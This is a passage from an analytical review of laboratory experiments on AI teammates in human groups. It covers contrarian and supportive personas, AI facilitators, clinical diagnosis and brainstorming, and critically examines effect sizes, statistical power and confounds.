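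The experiment doesn't show that AI teammates fail to help with creative or ethical tasks. Eight of the ten estimates for these tasks favour the groups with AI, although all the estimates within a task share one human-only comparison group. The effect of one supportive AI on film plots was 0.336, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.074. In the ethical task, the difference between groups with two supportive AIs and human-only groups was 0.50. A rough 95% interval for that difference, treating the two averages as independent and not correcting for multiple tests, is 0.09 to 0.91, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

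This uncertainty is mainly due to the small samples. The comparison between 30 people with two AIs and 93 people in human-only groups had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its true size was at least about 0.58 standard deviations. For the one-AI condition, which had about twice as many people as the two-AI condition, the minimum was about 0.47. Correcting for multiple tests raises both minimums. Many useful educational programmes have smaller effects than these, so the experiment would probably have missed a similar benefit from an AI teammate.

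The ethical estimates also don't fit well with the idea that people reason better about moral questions when somebody disagrees with them. One contrarian AI had no apparent effect, while the largest estimate comes from two AIs that agreed with people and asked for their views. Perhaps people explain themselves more fully to a friendly listener. In a companion analysis of the moral discussions, Yan (2025) found more claims with reasons or qualifications in groups with a supportive AI than in human-only groups. But the largest estimate comes from only 30 people and may not hold up.

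### Psychological safety and discussion quality

After the second attempt, participants rated how safe they had felt in their team, and raters scored the chat transcripts. Yan and colleagues conclude that contrarian personas consistently undermined psychological safety and discussion quality in mixed teams. Their main estimates for one contrarian AI are −0.671 for safety and −0.856 for discussion quality, both significant after correction.

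These figures apply only to the film-plot task. The researchers' statistical model uses that task as its reference category, so the coefficient for "one contrarian AI" is the AI's effect on groups that wrote plots. The effect in another task is the sum of that coefficient and the interaction coefficient for that task. For safety in the ethical task, the interaction is 0.604, so the effect is −0.671 + 0.604, or −0.067. The averages in the appendix make the pattern easier to see.

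| Outcome | Task | Three people | One contrarian AI | One supportive AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | Creative | 0.187 | −0.484 | 0.339 |
| Psychological safety | Ethical | −0.024 | −0.091 | 0.324 |
| Psychological safety | Analytical | 0.180 | −0.128 | 0.177 |
| Discussion quality | Creative | 0.121 | −0.735 | 0.712 |
| Discussion quality | Ethical | −0.345 | −0.469 | 0.314 |
| Discussion quality | Analytical | 0.034 | −0.010 | 0.759 |

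One contrarian AI did almost no harm to safety in the ethical task or to discussion quality in the survival task. Safety fell by 0.31 in the survival task, but the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

Yan and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a contrarian AI improves analytical performance but causes social harm. However, the benefit comes from one task, and the harm appears clearly only in another. In the survival task, the contrarian AI greatly improved individual performance, barely changed the quality of discussion and may have reduced safety. An organisation that wants to use a contrarian AI for problems with a correct answer therefore has less reason to worry than the paper's summary suggests, at least when the group includes two people.

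The contrarian AI may still do the same harm in every task. None of the interactions for safety or discussion quality is significant after correction, although the difference in discussion quality between the survival and film-plot tasks comes close (p = 0.059). People who faced two contrarian AIs felt less safe than people in human-only groups in every task, by 0.88 standard deviations in the creative task and about 0.6 in the other two, though each estimate comes from only 29 or 30 people.

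Group members may take criticism differently on different tasks. Rejecting a plot idea means rejecting something a teammate invented, whereas objecting to taking the compass in a survival task may seem helpful. In the survival chats that Yan, Jin and colleagues analysed, participants gave the contrarian AI a median of 5 out of 7 for supportiveness, only one point below the supportive AI. Most of them evidently did not find it hostile, despite its instructions.

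A supportive AI improved discussion quality by a similar amount in all three tasks, between 0.59 and 0.73 standard deviations. However, the raters scored the whole chat, including the AI's messages. The scoring guide gave more credit when members asked questions and connected their contributions to other people's, and the supportive AI was instructed to ask questions and build consensus. Chats got the lowest engagement score if members ignored or dismissed ideas, and the contrarian AI was instructed to dismiss them. The differences in scores may therefore partly measure whether the AIs followed their prompts. Raters would have to score only the human messages to find out whether people discussed the task better.

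*Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a companion analysis of the film-plot chats, supports this concern, reporting that the AIs themselves produced most of the challenges in the discussion. The contrarian AI apparently added disagreement without making people much more critical of one another's ideas, and their plots did not improve.

The safety questionnaire has a related limitation because it asks about the team as a whole. A person who felt unsafe may have been wary only of the AI, or may have become wary of the other human too. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reported two randomised experiments in which exposure to an AI changed how people interacted with one another, including their shared language and social cohesion. Yan and colleagues would need separate ratings of each teammate to see whether something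 similar happened in their groups.

The researchers tried to find out how the contrarian AI made people feel less safe, using a program that counts words associated with emotion, politeness, conflict and other categories. Contrarian AIs used far fewer positive words than supportive ones. But across all nine types of language, word choice explained only 0.09 of the drop in safety, which is indistinguishable from zero, and left 0.56 unexplained. Yan and colleagues suggest that turn-taking or the timing of replies may be responsible. Since both personas followed the same timing rules, a more likely explanation is that word counts miss much of what makes a message unpleasant. For example, "not convinced" is hardly offensive on its own, but it can hurt as a reply to someone's favourite idea.

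### Whether people noticed the AIs

At the end of the experiment, participants judged whether each teammate was human or AI, or said they were not sure. They correctly identified 30.8% of the AIs, mistook 52.4% for humans and were unsure about the rest.

Participants labelled 30.8% of their AI teammates as AI, but they also labelled 27.6% of their human teammates as AI, so the first figure overstates how much they noticed. Chance could explain the gap of about three percentage points. The question itself probably prompted some suspicion, since the researchers had not told participants beforehand that a teammate might be an AI.

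This fits other recent evidence. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people hold five-minute conversations with a person and an AI at the same time and then decide which was human. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. Groups can offer more clues, such as message length. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), an experiment with mixed group chats, AI agents wrote much longer messages than people, who averaged 5.3 words. The AIs' messages were also longer in the survival chats, with a median of 16 to 18 words compared with 9 to 11 for people's, but participants evidently made little use of this clue.

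Yan and colleagues coined the term "social blindspot" for the influence that an AI can have on a group whose members don't recognise it as an AI. Controlling for people's ability to detect the AI hardly changed the main social results. For one contrarian AI in the film-plot task, the estimate for safety went from −0.671 to −0.670. The harm therefore seems unlikely to have come mainly from a few people who spotted the AI and resented it.

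The more detailed analysis of detection is less convincing because the same score can mean different things in different kinds of group. The researchers' index averages how well a person recognised AIs and how well they recognised humans. People in human-only groups had no AIs to recognise, so they all received the same neutral value for that half, and their scores reflect only how readily they called people human.

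The other problem appears to be a mistake in the appendix's comparison of supportive and contrarian groups among good and poor detectors. The listed difference in satisfaction is 43.08 for every task and for both levels of detection ability, on a questionnaire with a maximum score of 50. The average answers to the ten questions add up to 43.06, so 43.08 looks like an average score rather than a difference. Until the researchers correct these tables, they are not reliable evidence that the personas had similar effects on satisfaction and safety at both levels of detection ability.

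Because the researchers concealed the AIs, the results don't depend on what participants expect from a machine. But that also makes the experiment less relevant to workplaces, where people usually know which colleagues are AIs. They might ignore rudeness from a machine, or discount even its good arguments.

### What the experiment left out

Yan and colleagues did not score anything that the groups produced together. In the survival task, members were supposed to agree on a ranking, which the researchers could have compared with the experts' list, but the performance results come only from individuals before and after the discussion. A group could have agreed on a poor ranking while one member learned a lot from the discussion, or agreed on an excellent ranking that its members did not adopt themselves. The experiment therefore provides no direct evidence on whether an AI teammate improves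 a group's decisions.

The experiment also lacks an AI-alone baseline, so it can't test for synergy. This would have been easy to add for the survival task by asking the model to rank the 12 items. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) scored teams of AIs this way on two similar exercises, set on the moon and at sea. If GPT-5 alone came close to the experts' ranking, participants might have done better to copy its answer than to discuss the ranking with it for ten minutes.

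The researchers also did not include a human who played the contrarian. A rude person with good survival knowledge might have had the same effects on members' rankings and sense of safety. The experiment shows what happened when an AI with a particular persona replaced a person, but not how much of the difference was due to the teammate being an AI.

Finally, the retest used the same problem and came within minutes, so a gain may only mean that participants remembered an answer, such as the fact that steel wool catches a spark.

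### Why a contrarian AI might have helped

The improvement on the survival task could have come from disagreement, from information or from simply reconsidering the ranking. Disagreement might have kept people from settling on a conventional ranking too early, much as it kept groups talking for longer in Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment with pilots. People gained 0.463 standard deviations more with one contrarian AI than with one supportive AI, which fits this explanation, but the difference isn't significant after correction (p = 0.126). More disagreement didn't bring more improvement either, since people with two contrarian AIs gained about 0.41 less than people with one. That comparison is hard to interpret because the second AI replaced the only other human.

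The information explanation is that people improved because the AI told them useful things. Both personas ran on the same model, but one may have given people more useful information than the other. The contrarian AI had to assert its own view, while the supportive one had to encourage other people's. Yan, Jin and colleagues found that the two wrote about the same number of words, but that claims supported by reasons were more closely connected to the rest of the discussion in the contrarian groups. People also improved more if a larger share of their own messages correctly applied a principle to the situation, whereas the amount they wrote did not predict improvement. This suggests that the content of the discussion mattered, although people who already understood how to make a fire might have both written better messages and learned more easily.

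Some of the AI's information was wrong. In one contrarian message that Yan, Jin and colleagues reproduce, the AI told its teammates that the lighter was useless without fluid, but that steel wool and sparks would easily start a fire. The experts ranked the lighter first and the steel wool second, so a person who believed the whole message would have moved the lighter away from the experts' ranking and the steel wool toward it.

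People might also have improved because the objections made them recheck their rankings, even if the objections contained nothing useful. Someone whose teammate keeps questioning their list without giving reasons may check it more carefully than someone whose teammate approves of everything. A second attempt alone cannot explain why the groups differed, because everyone attempted the task twice.

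A new experiment could separate these explanations by varying independently whether the AI disagrees and whether it supplies facts. If only the information matters, an agreeable AI that mentions the same facts should help as much as a contrarian one. If disagreement or reconsideration matters, an AI that objects without offering facts should still help. To tell those two apart, researchers could ask some people to review their rankings alone for ten minutes. If they improved as much as people whose AI objected without giving facts, the group's disagreement would have added nothing beyond reconsideration.

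Yan and colleagues could start by using their existing data to check which items people moved after the discussion. If people followed the AI's information, their rankings should have improved mostly on items the AI was right about and worsened on items it was wrong about, such as the lighter. If they just thought harder, their rankings should also have improved on items nobody mentioned in the chat.

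## Laboratory experiments on problems with a correct answer

The AI in Córdova and colleagues' hiring experiment had no facts of its own about the candidates' quality, unlike the contrarian AI in the survival exercise. Groups with the AI still chose the best candidate more often, but most of the gain seems to have come from more groups reaching agreement. In a larger experiment, a similar AI did not significantly improve decisions.

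### A facilitator that did not know the answer

Each group of three had to choose one of three candidates for a university post. The researchers rated every candidate as average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding, and told participants that the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All members saw the ratings for the same four attributes, and each also saw the ratings for two attributes that nobody else saw. The best candidate had four exceptional ratings and the others had three each. Before the chat, one member's information favoured the best candidate, and the other two members' favoured one rival each.

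An invented example with fewer facts shows how a question can change such a decision. Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing between candidates X, Y and Z, and the best candidate is the one with the most strengths. All three know one strength of each candidate. The table shows the strengths that only one person knows.

| Known only to | X | Y | Z | Favourite before the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 | 0 | X |
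| Ben | 0 | 2 | 0 | Y |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 2 | Z |

Including the strengths that everyone knows, X has four strengths, and Y and Z have three each. But if all three people mention only the strengths of their own favourite, the group hears three for each option. Carla knows a fourth strength of X but has little reason to mention it while she is arguing for Z. If an AI asks her what else she knows about X and Y, she mentions it, and X wins by four to three. The AI could also post a summary showing the three-way tie, so that Carla can see that her fact breaks it.

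In the experiment, a program checked the chat for new messages every ten seconds. When it found one, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how much the group would benefit from each of three types of message: a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or an objection to the option the group currently favoured. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of that type in fewer than 75 words. A third of the groups had one AI that posted to everyone. In another third, each member had their own AI, whose messages nobody else saw. The remaining groups had no AI.

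The shared AI also had help that it wouldn't have in most meetings. Its instructions listed which attributes each member had private information about, but not the ratings. The AI could therefore ask the right person about teaching, for instance, without knowing whether the answer would favour anyone.

| | No AI | Private messages | Messages to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that all voted for the best candidate | 15 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 26 of 46 |
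| Groups that all voted for the same candidate | 23 of 46 | 37 of 46 | 38 of 46 |
| Private facts shared about the best candidate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Repeating facts that everyone had | baseline | −52% | −38% (not significant) |
| Messages agreeing on a candidate | baseline | +57% | +59% |
| Messages organising the decision | baseline | +19% (not significant) | +54% |

Across both kinds of AI, the success rate rose by 24 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 41. The benefit is probably real, but it could be modest. The researchers excluded 48 groups under rules they had set in advance, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. These exclusions could distort the comparison if the AI affected who dropped out.

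The table's second row, which follows from the odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous votes, changes the interpretation of the first. Among groups that agreed on a candidate, 65% of those without an AI were right (15 of 23), compared with 70% of those with private messages and 68% of those with messages to the group. Far more groups agreed when they had an AI, but those that did were about as likely to be right as groups that agreed without one.

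The additional agreement is still useful, since it was mostly on the right candidate. With private messages, for example, 11 more groups agreed on the best candidate and only 3 more agreed on a wrong one. But only a unanimous vote counted as correct, and the accuracy bonus also required one. A hiring committee that decides by majority might have chosen the right person anyway, so the benefit of AI there could be much smaller than in the headline figures.

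### Sharing more facts or making better use of them

The AI affected sharing less than it affected decisions. Groups that received its messages together shared 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without an AI. Groups whose members received the messages privately shared 1.9, which was not significantly more than in groups without an AI. Yet they chose the best candidate just as often as groups that received the messages together.

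Córdova and colleagues also counted how many members of each group had enough information by the end of the chat to see that the best candidate was ahead. At least two members had enough in 18 of the 46 groups without an AI, 23 of those with messages to the group and 13 of those with private messages. The groups with private messages made more correct decisions even though fewer of them had spread the decisive facts widely.

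By a rough estimate from the same data, the additional sharing accounts for only one or two of the 11 extra groups that succeeded with a shared AI. Without an AI, 60% of groups succeeded when all three members had enough information, but only 25% did when one member had enough. If the unaided groups had spread information as well as those with a shared AI, but had used it no better, about 16 or 17 of the 46 would have succeeded, compared with the 15 that actually did.

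This estimate relies on some very small subgroups, and the measure doesn't count useful remarks that don't name an attribute, such as "A is exceptional in three areas". Even so, the estimate suggests that the AI helped mainly by getting groups to act on information they already had. Members may have trusted a fact more after seeing it in a summary, or they may have been more willing to give up their own favourite. Groups sent a similar number of messages with and without the AI, so it didn't help by making people talk longer. Members of groups with an AI also didn't give higher ratings for how well the discussion flowed or how well the group had pooled its information.

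### A larger experiment without a gain

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea on 281 groups of five. Each group had to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event, using facts that the researchers had divided among the members. Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either GPT-4o or a sixth participant. The main instructions for both kinds of facilitator were to make sure that everyone contributed and to keep track of the pros and cons.

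GPT-4o increased the amount of information that groups shared, mainly by getting the least active members to take part. But neither GPT-4o nor the human facilitators significantly changed the final decision. With about 70 groups per condition, this experiment had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the one Córdova and colleagues found, if unaided groups succeeded about as often as in the hiring experiment.

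The most likely reason for the different results is that the city problem was harder. Each member's facts favoured the same wrong city, so a group could begin in complete agreement. In the hiring experiment, members began with different favourites, one of which was correct. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment with pilots, human groups did far better when they began with this kind of disagreement than when all members favoured the same wrong answer. Sharing a few more facts may be enough to settle a disagreement but not to change the minds of a group that already agrees.

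The two AIs also worked differently. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds, whether or not the group needed a message, and was not assigned to argue for a rival option. GPT-5 posted only when it judged that a message would help, and it had information about which members knew what. Any of these differences could explain why only one of the experiments found a benefit. As a next step, Córdova and colleagues suggest testing their AI on groups whose members all initially favour the same wrong option, which would show whether the difficulty of the problem explains the different results.

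### An AI that contributes answers

A facilitator leaves people to solve the problem, but an AI with knowledge of the subject can also propose an answer. Some of the clearest evidence on this comes from medical diagnosis. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. A clinician and an AI each assessed a case independently, and the AI then wrote a synthesis noting where they agreed and disagreed.

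| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clinician with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician with AI, clinician's assessment first | 82% |
| Clinician with AI, AI's assessment first | 85% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Clinicians using the AI in either of the two ways scored higher than those using conventional resources, by about 7 and 10 percentage points. The AI augmented their performance but did not produce synergy, because the AI alone scored at least as well as the clinicians who used it, with no statistically significant difference. The simplest explanation is that clinicians improved by moving towards the AI's answers. The trial didn't involve groups, so it can't show whether several clinicians discussing a case would accept a correct answer from an AI as readily as one clinician does.

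Several people and several AIs can do better together if they make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups by combining diagnoses that people and AI models had made separately. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the study used more than 2,100 written cases, five AI models and over 40,000 diagnoses. The mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AIs.

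This is better evidence for synergy than the clinical trial provides, but the members of these groups didn't have to persuade each other. In a real meeting, an easy way to keep the doctors' mistakes independent of the AI's would be to collect all their diagnoses before anyone sees the AI's.

Cominelli, Galatolo and colleagues (2026), in *Teaming Up with Artificial Agents in Non-routine Analytical Tasks*, put an AI into live teams at the University of Pisa. Teams had 25 minutes to escape from a room by solving four puzzles, which involved anagrams, number patterns, history and geography, and a secret code. Twenty teams had three people. In the other 57, GPT-4 replaced one person and spoke through a plain computer, an on-screen avatar or a realistic humanoid robot called Abel.

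| Team | Escaped in time |
|---|---|
| Three people | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Two people and a plain computer | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Two people and an avatar | 13 of 23 (57%) |
| Two people and the robot | 14 of 18 (78%) |

Overall, 67% of the teams with an AI escaped, 18 percentage points less than the human-only teams. The gap has a rough 95% interval from −2 to 38 points, so the AI may have been nearly as useful as the person it replaced or much less useful. Average times were similar, at about 20 minutes for human-only teams and 19 for teams with an AI. The samples are too small to show whether giving the AI a face or a body made any difference.

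The AI helped with the anagrams, where teams had to find the odd one out among seven scrambled words. Teams with an AI took about four minutes on average, compared with nearly seven for human-only teams, and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. There was no such difference in time on the three later puzzles. Since finding scrambled words is a language task, the pattern fits the idea that an AI helps most where it can supply the answer. But the anagrams were also the first puzzle, so the AI may just have helped teams get started.

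Teams with an AI also made fewer wrong attempts, averaging 3.8 per completed puzzle compared with 7.3 (p = 0.05). However, a team with only two people may make fewer guesses, and GPT-4 answered only when somebody spoke to it. The AI did not attempt the puzzles alone in any of the four conditions. The experiment took place in spring 2024, and newer models would probably solve more puzzles.

An AI that contributes freely can also take over the discussion. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of three students with 37 teams of two students and GPT-4. The teams ranked items for surviving on the moon or in the cold. GPT-4 wrote messages about three times as long as the students' and used more language typical of leaders, but it also repeated itself more. The study analysed the conversations rather than the accuracy of the rankings. An AI that leads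 the discussion should help the group when it is right, but may harm it when it is wrong because a long, confident message is hard to ignore.

### An AI that objects

There is less direct evidence that an AI helps a group by challenging it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model played devil's advocate in human groups. In exit interviews, one junior member said that the AI had made them feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But junior members described its effect on decisions as subtle, and one thought the group should save its energy if the outcome was going to be the same. These comments suggest that an AI can make dissent easier, but they do not show whether the groups made better decisions.

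Objections may not explain the hiring experiment's result. More participants saw an objection when the AI posted to the whole group than when it sent private messages (76% compared with 56%), and more saw a prompt to a quiet member (59% compared with 22%), but the two conditions had identical success rates. Summaries are a more plausible cause, because nearly everyone in both conditions saw one.

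That inference is weak because the model's objections depended on how the conversation was going. Groups that settled quickly on a wrong candidate may have received more objections, and may have done even worse without them. To find out, researchers would need to randomly choose which groups can receive objections.

### What the AI could do alone

The AI in the hiring experiment could only have guessed without the members' information, but a model with all 30 ratings would just have to count the exceptional ones. If members had pasted their information into a chatbot, their groups would almost certainly have succeeded more often than the 56.5% rate they achieved with the AI's help. Facilitation therefore makes most sense when people can't or won't give the AI their information, or when much of what they know isn't written down.

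Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested how much worse models perform when the facts are spread across a team. Each model first attempts the benchmark's 240 tasks alone, with all the facts. It then repeats the tasks it solved, once in a team that works normally and once in a team where one member causes a problem. Because models are scored only on tasks they solve alone, the benchmark separates their ability as teammates from their ability to find the answer.

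Working alone, GPT-6 Astra solved 238 of the 240 tasks. It solved 98% of those again in a team where no teammate caused a problem, but its score fell to 76.5% when one did. The best score in the benchmark when a teammate caused a problem was 82.2%, from Gemini 4 Argon with extra time to reason.

One of the tasks comes from an earlier experiment in which groups of three students pooled clues to work out who had caused a car crash. In that experiment, 93% of the 15 cooperative human groups named the right driver. When the teammate with the missing clues shared them, all five leading closed models and five of the seven open-weight models also named the right driver. But when that teammate became upset and went quiet, the models did so in only 20% of runs.

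The cooperative student groups' 93% should be compared with the models' results with a helpful teammate, because nobody in those groups had withdrawn. The 93% therefore doesn't show that people are much better than models at drawing out a silent colleague. The figure is also uncertain, since it comes from only 15 groups, and a second experiment in the same study found 85% among 14 groups. The task does show that a model can fail to get the one fact it needs from somebody else, even on a problem it can solve easily.

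Another task shows why a question's wording may matter. An expedition must choose where to spend the night, and one driver has heard an evacuation order on the radio but thinks it is about something else. Claude Opus 5.5 asked whether anyone had news about the river, and the driver mentioned the order. When DeepSeek V4 Pro asked for general updates, the driver reported only that the trucks were ready, and the team chose a place in the evacuation zone.

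Wu and colleagues wrote the driver's replies in advance, so this example doesn't prove that people respond the same way. But it might help explain why a general request to share information did little in the city experiment, while an AI that could identify whom to ask about each subject was more successful.

The leading closed models also tended to give way in negotiations with a pushy teammate. They asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of runs but accepted a deal that was worse for the team in 81%. Most of these deals were only slightly worse, but a group that wants an AI to challenge it probably needs to give the AI clear instructions to do so.

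### When the AIs outnumber the expert

Adding more AIs doesn't reliably solve these problems. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports experiments in which teams of four language models discussed each problem for four rounds and then decided by majority vote. On five sets of difficult questions, the teams scored between 6.3% and 41.1% below their best member. For example, if the best member alone would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, a team that scored 25% lower would answer 60 correctly.

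Telling the team which member was the expert didn't close the gap, and on a survival-ranking exercise it helped only modestly. The models mostly failed to use the expert's knowledge because they looked for a compromise between the expert's answer and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Earlier research found that human teams usually match their expert on such exercises once they know who it is. Because the models tended to compromise, a member instructed to sabotage the team did little damage.

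No people took part in these experiments, and the survival exercises used small, older models. Still, the results suggest a risk for groups of people and AIs: if one person knows the answer and several AIs seek a compromise, the AIs could pull the group away from that answer, even when everybody knows who the expert is.

### Which explanation has the best support

Of the three ways an AI might help with these problems, supplying a correct answer has the best support. The clinical trial randomised its participants, found clear gains and measured how well the AI did alone, so the source of the improvement is fairly clear. The anagram puzzle also supports this explanation. The main weakness is that the strongest result comes from clinicians who each worked alone with an AI. Where the AI is this good, a group may also add nothing to its answer.

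The evidence that an AI improves decisions by helping groups pool information is weaker than it appears from the hiring experiment. Both facilitation experiments found that an AI can get people to share more, but the additional facts didn't significantly improve decisions about the cities and can explain only a small part of the gain in hiring. The hiring experiment is better evidence that an AI can help people who disagree settle on a good option.

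The idea that AI helps by challenging the group has the least support. The best evidence for it is that groups improved on the survival ranking with a contrarian AI, but that AI also supplied facts, which may explain the improvement. A single experiment could test both information pooling and challenge by randomly assigning groups to receive only summaries, only prompts to quiet members, or only objections. Researchers should report the majority's choice as well as the unanimous one, so that a gain in agreement isn't mistaken for a gain in accuracy.

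## Laboratory experiments on creative work

Creative tasks have no single right answer for an AI to give, but it can supply ideas, which judges usually rate well. Judges tend to rate the work of groups that use AI as highly as the work of groups without it, or slightly higher. But members of groups that use AI often contribute fewer ideas themselves, and ideas from different people tend to become more alike.

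### One AI or several

*Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024) reports an early large experiment with 435 professionals and students in 122 teams of three to five. Each team wrote a series of articles about job hunting for college students and developed a digital strategy for a traditional retail chain. Some teams had no AI, some shared one ChatGPT session running GPT-4, and some had a session for each member. In a second experiment, 139 people did the same tasks alone with ChatGPT. Six judges, who didn't know who had used AI, rated each piece of work from 1 to 10.

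| | Average overall quality |
|---|---|
| One person with AI | 5.22 |
| Team without AI | 5.59 |
| Team sharing one AI | 5.99 |
| Team with one AI per member | 5.97 |

After adjusting for differences between the teams, the researchers estimated that AI raised overall quality by 0.42 points and novelty by 0.34. The gain in usefulness (0.25) was not statistically significant. The effects were modest, and access to AI explained less than 4% of the variation in quality.

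Teams in which every member had an AI did no better than teams that shared one. The plausible range for the difference was −0.30 to 0.17 points, so the extra AIs probably added less than half of what the first one did. Teams with several AIs were more likely to do either very well or very badly. They did better when one or two members wrote most of the prompts, but this may be because those teams had a member who was good at using ChatGPT.

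The people who worked alone with AI scored 0.38 points below the human-only teams, but they also finished much sooner. Adjusting for time reduced the gap to 0.15 points, which was no longer significant. This doesn't prove that they would have matched the teams if made to work longer, because those who chose to spend more time may have been more careful anyway.

Members of teams with AI were more confident in their team and more satisfied with it. They did not report significantly better coordination or sharing of information, so there is little sign that the AI improved how they worked together. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so the size of the gain is mostly of historical interest. The experiment can't test for synergy because ChatGPT never did the tasks alone.

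### Teams of AIs and teams of people

*Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* provides the missing AI-alone baseline, but for different tasks. Teams proposed one idea for each of several problems, such as reducing plastic waste, keeping employees from leaving, or coping with a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry". Human teams talked for up to 12 minutes per problem. GPT-4.1 then rewrote every idea in the same style so that the five human judges couldn't easily tell who had written it.

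The judges rated novelty and usefulness separately. For each problem, the researchers rescaled the ratings so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 1, and then multiplied the two:

creativity = novelty × usefulness

Multiplying the novelty and usefulness scores favours balanced ideas. An idea that scores 0.5 on both gets 0.25, while one that scores 0.9 for novelty and 0.1 for usefulness gets 0.09, although both pairs add up to 1.

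| Team size | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One | not tested | 0.253 |
| Three | 0.155 | 0.280 |
| Six | 0.142 | 0.271 |

Like the AI teams, human teams did no better with six members than with three. Most of the AI teams' lead came from the model rather than from teamwork, since a single GPT-4.1 agent's lead over three people was about four fifths as large as that of three agents. Discussion helped GPT-4.1 when the agents repeatedly proposed a new idea and compared it with the existing ones (0.308, versus 0.212 without discussion). It made much less difference to o3, which reasons at length before it answers.

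Across all the models, AI ideas scored 0.532 for novelty and human ideas 0.309, while usefulness was almost the same (0.583 and 0.569). People's ideas also tended to be novel or useful but seldom both, which lowered their overall scores because the researchers multiplied the two ratings. When they added the ratings instead, the AI teams' lead was only slightly smaller.

The AIs' top ideas also scored higher. The top 5% of AI ideas averaged 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the top 5% of human ideas. The best AI idea scored 0.77 and the best human idea scored 0.48, but that comparison is less fair because the judges saw 4,541 ideas from AI teams and only 341 from human teams. With that many more attempts, the AIs would probably have had the best single idea even if they were no more creative on average.

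No team in this experiment included both people and AIs. Synergy would be hard to achieve, because a group of people and GPT-4.1 would have to beat the 0.253 that GPT-4.1 scored alone.

### When an AI joins the brainstorming

In experiments, people sometimes produce fewer ideas when an AI joins their group. Kamada, Manakitrungrueng and Yuizono (2025), in *Simply Incorporating Generative AI into Groups Is Not Enough*, had 24 people brainstorm in groups of three on Slack. Each group had 15 minutes per topic, such as how a café could increase its sales. In some rounds, members could also ask GPT-4o mini for ideas, which it gave three at a time.

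Groups wrote an average of 17.4 ideas of their own without the AI, but only 8.1 with it. With the AI, people's ideas made up about 40% of the total, so groups ended up with roughly 20 ideas, not many more than without it. Two raters found no significant difference in the quality of the human ideas. Members reported slightly less effort with the AI (5.0 out of 7, compared with 5.7), though chance could explain that difference, and psychological safety hardly changed.

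Every group brainstormed first without the AI and then with it, so the drop may be partly due to some members being tired or bored by the second round.

In *When AI Joins the Brainstorm*, La Scala, Berney and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned student groups to work with or without an AI. The 96 participants were designing digital products for a university course and posted short, anonymous ideas on a shared board. In the live version, everyone saw each idea immediately, and in the groups with AI, GPT-4o added one idea after every three from the students. In the other version, students wrote in rounds and saw everyone's ideas only when a round ended, including two per round from GPT-4o in the groups with AI.

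In the live version, students with the AI each produced fewer ideas, by about 0.6 standard deviations (94% interval 0.07 to 1.22). In the rounds, the AI had no clear effect on the number of ideas. La Scala and colleagues suggest that the AI's posts interrupted students' thinking, much as other people's talk does in a spoken brainstorm. An AI that adds one idea for every three human ideas increases the group's total only if people's own output falls by less than a quarter.

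GPT-4o's ideas were more original than the students' (0.64 compared with 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1). During the rounds, however, students who saw the AI's ideas wrote slightly less original ones themselves, although the interval for this difference just includes zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the analysis treated students as independent even though they worked in only 23 groups. Students still rated the board more highly when it included the AI, so whether people like an AI teammate is a poor measure of whether it made them more productive.

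The AI does not always crowd people out. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), 54 people in ten teams met in person to list the benefits and risks of a new AI product and ways to reduce the risks. Six teams considered a chatbot companion, and four considered a system for allocating kidneys. Half of the teams for each product could use GPT-4.1 through a digital whiteboard.

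| | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas about the chatbot | 163 | 242 | +48% |
| Ideas about the kidney system | 98 | 138 | +41% |

The paper's text gives the second increase as 22%, but that figure matches only the number of benefits. Fewer than 25% of the ideas came directly from the AI. If that applies to all 380 ideas from teams with AI, people in those teams wrote at least 285 themselves, compared with 261 in the teams without AI.

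The design of the tool may explain why people kept contributing. An earlier version posted its own ideas every few minutes, and participants found it intrusive and patronising. Govers and colleagues changed it to wait for requests and begin with hints rather than finished ideas. Teams mostly turned to it when stuck or short of time, and they particularly liked having it sort their notes into groups. One participant admitted that the team became less critical of the AI's suggestions under time pressure.

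For the chatbot, expert raters found the ideas from teams with AI more plausible and easier to apply, but generally no more novel. For the kidney system, the AI made little difference to quality. There were only three teams of each kind for the chatbot and two of each kind for the kidney system, so one unusually productive team could account for much of the difference.

Groups gained more from AI in these spoken meetings than in Kamada and colleagues' text chats, which fits the prediction that AI helps more when people would otherwise have to take turns. But this is weak support, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Yan and colleagues, who also used text chat, found that no kind of AI teammate significantly improved film plots.

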